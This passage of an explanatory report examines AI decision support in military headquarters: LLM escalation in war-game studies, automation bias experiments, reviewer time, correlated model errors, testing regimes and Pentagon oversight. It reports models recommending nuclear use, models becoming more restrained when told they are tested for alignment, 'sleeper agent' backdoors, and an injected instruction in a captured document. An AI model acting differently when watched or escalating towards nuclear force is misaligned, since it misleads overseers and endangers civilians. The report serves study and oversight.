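The goals in the prompt may explain more of that variation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. When the models set their own goals, both sides avoided war, even after the researchers gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

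League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If a version had a 40% chance of ending in nuclear use, three runs would all avoid it about 22% of the time. Their models also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson say they cannot tell which difference mattered.

Payne's own transcripts support the idea that goals and roles matter. In his scenarios, he cast some players as aggressors and warned them that "this opportunity may not come again". Claude cited both its role and that warning when it threatened a strategic attack. Payne also told the models that one country's leader was unpredictable, and Gemini, playing that leader, presented unpredictability as a deliberate tactic. A model that follows its instructions well will play an aggressive leader aggressively, so its behaviour in that role is little evidence of what it would advise a cautious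 leader.

The list of permitted actions can have a similar effect. Half of Drinkall's 30 actions were military strikes, and he acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. Jensen and colleagues tested for this by repeating some questions with "None of the above" added to the choices. Models chose it in 40 of 136 answers and wrote their own proposals. At least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of these proposals to the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The original lists had therefore made the advice somewhat more forceful, but most of the advice did not result from them.

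The most dramatic change in Payne's tournament coincided with deadlines. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was so passive that it lost to every opponent except itself, and it reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its appearances. In games with a deadline, it reached that threshold every time and won six of eight. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including one about a regime's survival and one about fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them. At the fictional headquarters, the deadline is only the departure of a refuelling aircraft, which is much less threatening than the defeat GPT-5.2 faced.

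A single sentence can also change what a model recommends. Jensen and colleagues added a statement that the country's survival was at stake, then mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM, but made no significant difference for the other five models. A worried officer might easily write such a sentence without meaning to influence the answer.

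### Whether instructions and training help

If one sentence can make advice more aggressive, another might make it less so. The best evidence comes from Chupilkin's *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to imagine leading a country that was considering a full-scale war to change another government's policy. They rated their willingness to attack from 0 to 100. He set each of five forecasts, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to high or low, which gave 32 versions. Each model rated every version ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

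Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The reasons behind the ratings also changed. The table shows how much each forecast moved the ratings, relative to the usual spread of a model's scores.

| Forecast | Effect without the sentence | Effect with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
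| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The models became more reluctant mainly because they gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian victims rose slightly, but this could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell to 0.06, so it rejected war almost regardless of the forecasts. That may be the right answer for an unprovoked attack, but a model that rejects everything would be useless for choosing between two lawful ways to defend a port.

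The sentence also mentioned a test but contained no instruction to be careful. Chupilkin's result is therefore a warning as well as a remedy, because a model that looks restrained in an obvious safety test may be less restrained in ordinary use. He does not claim that any model was being deceptive.

A headquarters could instead build caution into the task. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game in which ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The prompt required ChatGPT to consider escalation risk, strategic priorities and institutional pressures before every move. To measure the effect of that requirement, researchers would have to play the same game with and without it.

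Training also appears to make models more restrained, although the evidence is indirect. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He has no access to OpenAI's training records and presents this as a hypothesis. Even under deadlines, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets and never deliberately chose all-out war. If Payne is right, the training made nuclear use less likely but did not rule it out. Armed forces may retrain commercial models for military work, and a version that refuses fewer requests could lose some of that restraint.

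### From a game to a headquarters

Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat a contest between models as a war game, because war games exist to study how people think. This objection counts against using Payne's tournament to predict what presidents would do, but less against using it to learn about the models. Panda and Reddie accept that such games can help with that.

People also escalate in war games. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game involving senior officials, ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people, according to Paul Bracken's *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). However, Reid Pauly, who studied declassified American games for *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), found that experienced players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The games themselves may encourage force. League and Dawson note that games give players a strong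 bias towards action, and Drinkall cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted games hide the human toll of war.

A high rate of escalation therefore needs to be compared with how people respond to the same scenarios, but Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues did not give their scenarios to people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) has a better starting point because it uses simulations that instructors designed to train people. The models choose an action each round and justify it, so researchers can compare their choices directly with people's.

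The model's role also matters. Payne's models acted as heads of state whose moves took effect at once, while a staff tool proposes something that a person may reject. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs, expects planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI when they have very little time. Experiments on human trust address how far people follow such advice.

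The percentages from these games are poor predictions for a system such as Maven, which has its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that developers must test each system separately. The instability is more likely than the percentages to carry over, because a real request contains many more details that can change the answer, including its wording, order and the name of the country. But precise reports about one incident may narrow the choice and make the advice steadier, as Shrivastava and colleagues found.

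Even a rare recommendation becomes likely to appear at least once when a staff uses a model often. Suppose the model includes a nuclear threat in 10% of its lists of options, and officers ask for ten lists during a crisis. If the lists are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one contains the threat. The commander may never see the threat, but an officer has to decide whether to delete an option that nobody at headquarters proposed.

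## What human approval adds

An officer can delete an unwanted nuclear threat from a list of options, but omissions are harder to notice. At the fictional headquarters, the commander approved the drone mission at 06:25, five minutes before the squadron had to leave. In that time, a commander can notice that a brief contradicts itself or something the commander already knows.

Whether the commander finds the relevant reports behind the brief depends mostly on luck. At two minutes each, the commander could open two of the 200 reports. If those two are picked at random, there is about a 3% chance that they include even one of the three that connect the jamming with the launchers, and one of those alone would look harmless. It would work better to ask the software what else happened in the hour after the launchers left, because it could search every report by time and find the jamming. But the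 brief puts the jamming and the launchers under separate headings, so the commander has little reason to ask.

### What a real review requires

| A reviewer needs | What this means | At the fictional headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to examine this decision, not just the average one | Five minutes for five issues |
| Evidence | The original reports, including those the summary left out | The commander could open them, but has no time to read them |
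| Competence | Enough knowledge to recognise a mistake | The air officer understands jamming, but nobody knows the port's control system |
| Authority to refuse | Permission to say no, and a workable way to do so | Refusing may mean that the squadron misses its refuelling aircraft |
| An alternative | A separate assessment to compare with the first | Every option sends the squadron to the drones |

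A review can fail if any one of these is missing. More time with the main targeting database would not have saved the school at Minab, for example, because the correction was in another system.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This would give commanders something to compare the AI's targets against, but only if the second source is independent. An old database compiled by hand would count as a non-AI source, for example, but the AI may have taken its mistake from that same database.

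A reviewer's approval rate shows little about the quality of the review. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones will reject 39 in total, 20 of them wrong, and approve about 96%. A reviewer who rejects 39 at random will have the same approval rate but catch only about two errors on average. To tell the two reviewers apart, somebody has to find out afterwards which recommendations were wrong.

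### Seventy-two seconds

The figure of 72 seconds per decision assumes that 20 people share 1,000 decisions an hour. Both numbers come from CSET's history of Maven, but they describe different settings. The XVIII Airborne Corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell when it matched the 2003 team. Army leaders hoped that firing units would one day make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. CSET does not report that 20 people ever reviewed 1,000 recommendations in an hour.

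In AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, uses "1,000 decisions an hour" differently, as the name of a check that the corps runs on the algorithms every 90 days. The 72 seconds therefore illustrate an ambition, and the real time per decision could be longer or much shorter.

| Arrangement for 1,000 recommendations an hour | Time for each |
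|---|---|
| Twenty people share them equally | 72 seconds |
| Two people must examine each one together | 36 seconds |
| Half of them arrive in one ten-minute burst | 24 seconds during the burst |
| One commander approves them all | 3.6 seconds |

Giving each recommendation ten minutes of one person's time would take 167 people. Alternatively, the 20 reviewers could spend 20 seconds on each of 900 routine cases and nine minutes on each of the other 100. This is a sensible use of their time if most of the mistakes are among the 100, but a mistake that looks routine would get only 20 seconds of review.

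The time available to review each AI identification depends on staffing. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* reports that Ukraine's Avengers, an AI system connected to Delta, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about 71 an hour. At that rate, one person on duty would have about 50 seconds for each, while 20 people on duty around the clock would have almost 17 minutes. Some of these cases need no decision, because identifying a vehicle is not the same as recommending a strike on it.

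Cogbill, who gave Maven a grade of "C", also described the corps's 90-day check. The software identifies an object as a tank, and an analyst, with somebody standing over them, confirms that it is one. This produces useful feedback, but an analyst who has already seen the software's answer may agree with it too easily, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. Having analysts label the image before they see the answer would be a cleaner test.

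### Experiments on automation bias

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though the evidence favours it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

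People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a beginner's overconfidence, which fades as people learn what AI gets wrong. There is less evidence about people at the top of the scale, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

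Changing an answer can also be sensible when a person is guessing and the adviser might know more. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got an average of 2.65 out of five right, barely better than chance.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of a similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as these civilians. They switched 8.5% of the time after advice from a well-tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing, while the civilians hardly responded to how well tested the adviser was. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets.

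The cadets were also more sceptical about AI's accuracy. Civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier work in which military participants trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how far to use it. These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey machines.

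Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52%. People who can see that their answer is right have less reason to change it, whatever they know about AI. Comparing cadets and civilians with equal practice scores would show how much of the difference remains. Cadets in their early twenties are also a poor guide to how generals behave when severely short of sleep.

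In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, civilians switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one in 9% of trials. Half of the AI's advice was wrong, so if the 9% is a share of all trials with AI advice, they followed wrong advice about 18% of the times they received it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat give a far higher range, writing that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong.

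Part of the gap may arise because participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a commander usually sees the finished synthesis first. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested something closer to the commander's situation. In it, 27 radiologists classified breast scans that came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong advice still misled many experts on this routine work.

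*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) tested whether people notice what a machine fails to report, which none of these three experiments did. Students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. When an automated aid failed to report an event, the students who relied on it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without an aid missed 3%, because they were still watching the instruments. The commander who never learned of the link between the jamming and the launchers was in the same position as the students with the aid.

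The broadest evidence on combining human and AI judgement is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human approval should therefore add most where the reviewer has knowledge the software lacks, such as what a pump for a nuclear plant looks like. It may make decisions worse where the software is better, as it probably is at fuel calculations.

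### The Vincennes, the Patriot and Petrov

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

The US Navy's inquiry described something closer to a misreading of the data. The system's recordings showed an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and only about seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch. The case shows that people under pressure can see what they expect instead of the correct data, but not that the crew weighed the computer's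 answer and distrusted it, or that always obeying the computer would be safer.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of failures in which the automated tracking and the equipment for telling friend from foe went wrong, and crews relied on the automatic settings, as was established practice. The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

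These crews had a role in the decision, but little time and no good second source of information. The incidents are not enough to estimate how often such trust is misplaced. That would require a record of every engagement, including those in which the same quick reactions helped crews intercept real missiles.

As Keating points out, people who call for a "human in the loop" presumably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported American missile launches. He correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles the system reported. He also knew that the system was new, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Petrov had the competence to assess the warning, a second source to check it against, and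 the willingness to contradict the machine.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that Petrov had only one alarm to weigh and the time to doubt it. An officer facing dozens of simultaneous alerts would have neither advantage. Petrov's success doesn't show that another officer would have decided the same way, and his reasoning would have failed if a real attack had begun with five missiles. He was also judging a warning, not deciding whether to launch, which was up to other people.

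Petrov and the crew of the Vincennes both trusted their own expectations over what the computer showed. Only Petrov's were correct, so a readiness to overrule machines is not enough. Evidence from outside the system he doubted helped him.

### Whether AI frees time for judgement

Supporters of military AI argue that it takes over clerical work and leaves officers more time to think. There is some evidence that it reduces clerical work. An intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division uses tools it built in Maven to combine records of its people, equipment and property. Its executive officer told DefenseScoop that the tools reduce "the amount of monotonous staff work". In a post that CSET quotes, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that AI can do in seconds what used to take hours or days. He also promised that "Humans will always make final decisions on what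 to shoot".

An article in War on the Rocks argues for smaller headquarters, which are easier to move and send out fewer radio signals, so an enemy has more trouble finding them. It proposes cutting mainly the work of producing information, such as collecting data and assembling briefings, and keeping the experienced officers who can challenge the resulting analyses.

The article describes several risks. Officers may trust polished work that they did not produce and cannot easily check, and a staff that never plans without AI may be unable to plan when the network fails. Losing a section chief can also disrupt a small staff more than a large one.

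Critics doubt that officers will have more time to judge, or that they will still be free to do so. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software structures the choice in advance, and their argument applies even to an officer with a whole day to decide. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that automation bias and opaque software make it harder for decision-makers to apply the law, and that civilian protection may decline as states accept statistical outputs in place of legal assessments.

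The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls the approval of a thousand targets a day rubber-stamping. One person on an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each target. The Center sees this pattern in Gaza, where officers described checking Lavender's selections for a few seconds each. Kahn and colleagues consider that account probably incorrect.

Much of the dispute is about how a headquarters uses the time that software saves. Suppose 20 officers handle 100 recommendations an hour, and clerical work takes up 15 of the 20 officer-hours available in that hour. Software then cuts the clerical work to three officer-hours, however many recommendations there are.

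| | Officers | Recommendations an hour | Time to judge each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| With AI, nothing else changes | 20 | 100 | About 10 minutes |
| With AI and a smaller staff | 8 | 100 | 3 minutes |
| With AI and a faster tempo | 20 | 1,000 | About 1 minute |
| With AI, a smaller staff and a faster tempo | 8 | 1,000 | 18 seconds |

The software is the same in every row, but the supporters' claim is true in the second row and the critics' claim is true in the last two. Commanders may have good reasons to choose the faster tempo, since a launcher they do not strike today may fire tomorrow. But they cannot use the same hour both to review more targets and to think longer about each one. People speaking publicly about Maven tend to praise speed and small teams, which suggests that not all of the saved time will go to judgement.

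### Skill loss

If Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are right that reliance on AI erodes a commander's judgement, the plan for smaller, more expert staffs will cause a problem years later. It removes much of the routine work from which junior officers now learn, and those officers are supposed to become the experts who question the AI.

The best evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. The doctors were experienced, but the rate at which they found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% of examinations before its introduction to 22.4% in the months afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of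 the drop.

Finding a growth is a visual skill that doctors use many times a day, while a general may plan a major military operation only a few times in a career. Command judgement could therefore fade more slowly than that visual skill, or it could be weaker to begin with and suffer more from lost practice. A draft US Senate defence bill would tell the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It is uncertain whether Congress will pass that text.

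### The hearing of September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered decision support systems as well as autonomous targeting tools and mentioned concern about the erosion of meaningful human control.

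The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, whose staff could have said how long Maven's users spend on a target and how many targets they refuse.

### What would settle the dispute

Logs of review times and opened documents could test the claims about Lavender, and they could also help show whether Maven frees time for judgement. If it does, reviewers should spend longer on each recommendation and open more of the original reports. If both figures fall as the number of recommendations rises, the critics are right that the time saved goes to handling more recommendations. The Pentagon can compare these figures before and after a change in staff or tempo if the software keeps such logs.

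The time reviewers spend doesn't show how well they judge, so the armed forces would also need to know how many mistakes they catch. In an exercise, organisers could plant false targets and divide experienced officers into three groups. The first would build its assessment without AI, the second would receive a finished AI synthesis, and the third would write down its own view before seeing the synthesis. The organisers would need about 100 planted errors per group to have a good chance of distinguishing a group that catches 60% of them from one that catches 40%, so a single exercise with five errors would be too small.

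War on the Rocks proposes that the Pentagon test smaller staffs at one pilot headquarters. The results would be much easier to interpret if a second headquarters kept its old structure for comparison, especially if both had to plan an operation with the network switched off, once at the start of the trial and again two years later. The junior officers' performance would be the most informative, because senior officers learned to plan before the software arrived and might do well for years even if nobody after them is learning the same skills.

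## Testing and safeguarding the whole chain

An exercise with planted false targets would test the people who approve recommendations. The earlier steps need testing too, together as well as separately.

Suppose that five steps (combining, ranking, summarising, comparing and approving) are each right 95% of the time, and that their errors are independent. All five would be right in only 77% of decisions (0.95⁵). For the whole chain to reach 95%, each step would have to be right about 99% of the time.

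In practice, errors are seldom independent. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right 95% of the time when the steps all fail on the same difficult mornings, but only 75% of the time when they always fail on different ones. Testing the steps separately cannot show where in this range a headquarters falls.

Testers also tend to give each component clean input. At the fictional headquarters, every step after the first would have passed such a test.

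### Checks that share the chain's errors

A later check can catch some of the 23 faulty decisions. Suppose it detects 60% of the detectable errors, and the staff then correct them.

| Final check | Faulty decisions left in 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| Can notice every kind of error | 9 |
| Cannot notice half of the errors | 16 |
| Makes the same errors as the chain | 23 |

A second language model can provide a quick, inexpensive check on the first, but it may miss errors because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model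 that graded others also overrated the less accurate ones, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Extra copies of one model add very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

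The evidence about models from different companies is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures probably overstate how many mistakes the models share, because the study measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always miss by the same amount in the same direction, although neither has made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement a researcher expects, since some questions are hard for every model.

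A headquarters can avoid much of this dispute by measuring how much the models' misses overlap on its own work, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 planted errors. If their misses were independent, about 4 errors would get past both models. If both miss the same 15, the second model catches only 5 of the 20 that the first missed.

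### One system in many headquarters

Suppose a new type of decoy has a 5% chance of fooling any one system. If ten headquarters all use the same system, the decoy has a 5% chance of fooling all ten. If they use ten independent systems, that chance is about one in ten trillion. The average number of headquarters fooled is the same in both cases, but with independent systems a neighbouring headquarters would probably disagree and raise the alarm. However, a shared system costs less to maintain, and one correction can reach every user.

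Every US combatant command has Maven, and NATO reported in June that its own version was fully ready for use, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report based on Reuters. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, partly because of worries about depending on an American company. Louis Mosley, a Palantir executive, said that neither the company nor the US government can switch the software off remotely, but this does not address the risk that every headquarters makes the same mistake. German and French systems could give the alliance a useful second opinion if they use different data and models.

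Maven has also depended on a single language model for some of its work. When the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude. A source told Reuters in March 2026 that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). By October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the company had replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

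The supplier's claim of "no operational impact" could mean only that the service stayed online. Models differed considerably in the CSIS and Scale AI test of crisis advice, so replacing one with another can change the advice even if the interface stays the same. Running both models on the same cases would show whether the advice changed.

In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Having more suppliers makes it easier to replace one, but each replacement requires a new test.

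### How a full test would work

A full test runs from the raw reports to the order the commander signs. The testers write the scenarios, so they know the right answers. In one version of the fictional morning, for example, the launchers really are preparing to fire and the jammer is protecting them. Famous historical cases are less suitable, because a language model may have been trained on accounts of how they ended. The testers then damage the information in ways that happen in real operations.

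| What the testers do | What the system and staff should do |
|---|---|
| Withhold the latest launcher images | State that the launchers' position is unknown |
| Add two reports that disagree about the drones | Show both and find out why they differ |
| Send one informant's claim in three formats | Count it once |
| Send yesterday's briefing again | Notice that it is out of date |
| Remove the label from an exercise report | Treat it as unverified |
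| Hide an instruction in a captured document | Ignore the instruction and warn the staff |

Eurasia Review proposes several of these tests and also suggests sending a simulated order towards a real operational system. Testers would record what the software blocked, what reached a person and how quickly the staff regained control.

Engineers can find the step that causes a failure by replacing one step's output with the correct answer and rerunning the scenario. If all five steps are equally reliable, correcting one raises the chain's success rate from 77% to 81%. A rise to 90% would show that the corrected step causes most of the failures.

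Testers should give the same scenarios to a staff without AI, to the AI alone and to a staff with AI. In early 2026, the US Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a testing system that could make this comparison. The system must also simulate failing networks and attacks on the models, according to Peck (2026) in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*. The project, called Mystic Depot, needs tests that suppliers cannot easily game, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*. These are requirements for a future system and don't show that one works.

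Speed is easy to measure, but the quality of a decision is harder to judge because a bad choice can turn out well by luck. Judges should therefore score each choice on the information available at the time, without knowing which staff made it. If the reports linked the jamming to the launchers, sending the squadron to the drones would be a poor choice, even if the launchers never fired.

Stated probabilities need their own score. A common one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a predicted attack doesn't come, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, so over many cases the score penalises overconfidence.

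The number of scenarios also affects how precisely a test can measure performance. If a staff gets 77 of 100 right, its true success rate could plausibly be from 68% to 84%. A run of 59 scenarios without a failure would justify 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 5%. Reaching the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 scenarios without a failure.

A system can also pass every test and fail later. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Ordinary changes in data, software and staff are a more common reason to keep testing, and CSET recommends that units recertify regularly. Airports test screeners on the job with software that inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and immediately alerts screeners to any they miss. A headquarters could do the same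 with false reports, as long as the software removed each one before anybody acted on it.

### Who does the testing

In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said the office had redundant and non-essential functions. Before the cut, DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, but only 94 people, including military staff, worked there, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

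The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, some in fields they did not know well. The testing office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) adds that the list included only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes. GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. Its figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they don't show how well anyone has tested AI decision support.

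The office has also removed its annual reports from public view. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is reasonable for new reports but less convincing for those that were online for years, since any serious adversary could have copied them.

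The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which moved under the research and engineering department in August 2025, is responsible for AI across the Pentagon. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The office's Responsible AI Division helps the armed forces assess and monitor AI, but it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO also found 29 of 64 planned efforts incomplete, as Military Times reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

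GAO surveyed officials from ten of these projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all 378. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be a good sign because it shows that someone had looked for them.

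NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to develop standards for responsible AI, and its revised 2024 strategy calls for a shared testing network. The strategy stresses traceability and reliability, but Eurasia Review notes that it doesn't prescribe a test of whether exercise reports can enter real operations. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules for dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. Such boards and rules describe how to test but don't provide results. An exercise such as NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026, with about 8,000 participants, would be a good place to run the comparison with and without AI.

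### How well the safeguards work

Armed forces have published few experiments on safeguards for decision support, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation and civilian software.

Links from each claim to its source make errors easier to find, as the case of the Chinese ship suggests, but a link can point to a document that doesn't support the claim. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked four AI search engines for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that citations fully supported only about 52% of the engines' sentences. Newer systems may do better, but somebody still has to open the links and check them. Links also don't show which reports a brief leaves out.

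Stating uncertainty helps most when readers have something else to rely on. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter gave instructor pilots in a simulator a decision aid that advised them on ice building up on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's changing level of confidence had fewer stalls. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues asked ordinary people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Seeing the AI's confidence helped them decide when to trust it but did not make their final answers more accurate. The pilots could draw on their training when the aid was unsure, while the people predicting incomes had little extra knowledge.

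The evidence for a second analysis is stronger. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) compared the usual practice of having two radiologists read every scan with a system in which AI sent the riskiest scans to two readers and the rest to one. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, and radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44% fewer readings. This supports using second reviewers where the risk is highest. However, engineers can check a cancer score against thousands of biopsies, while a headquarters seldom gets such clear answers. Its second analyst also needs different data or a different method, because two people who read the same incomplete summary will both miss what it leaves out.

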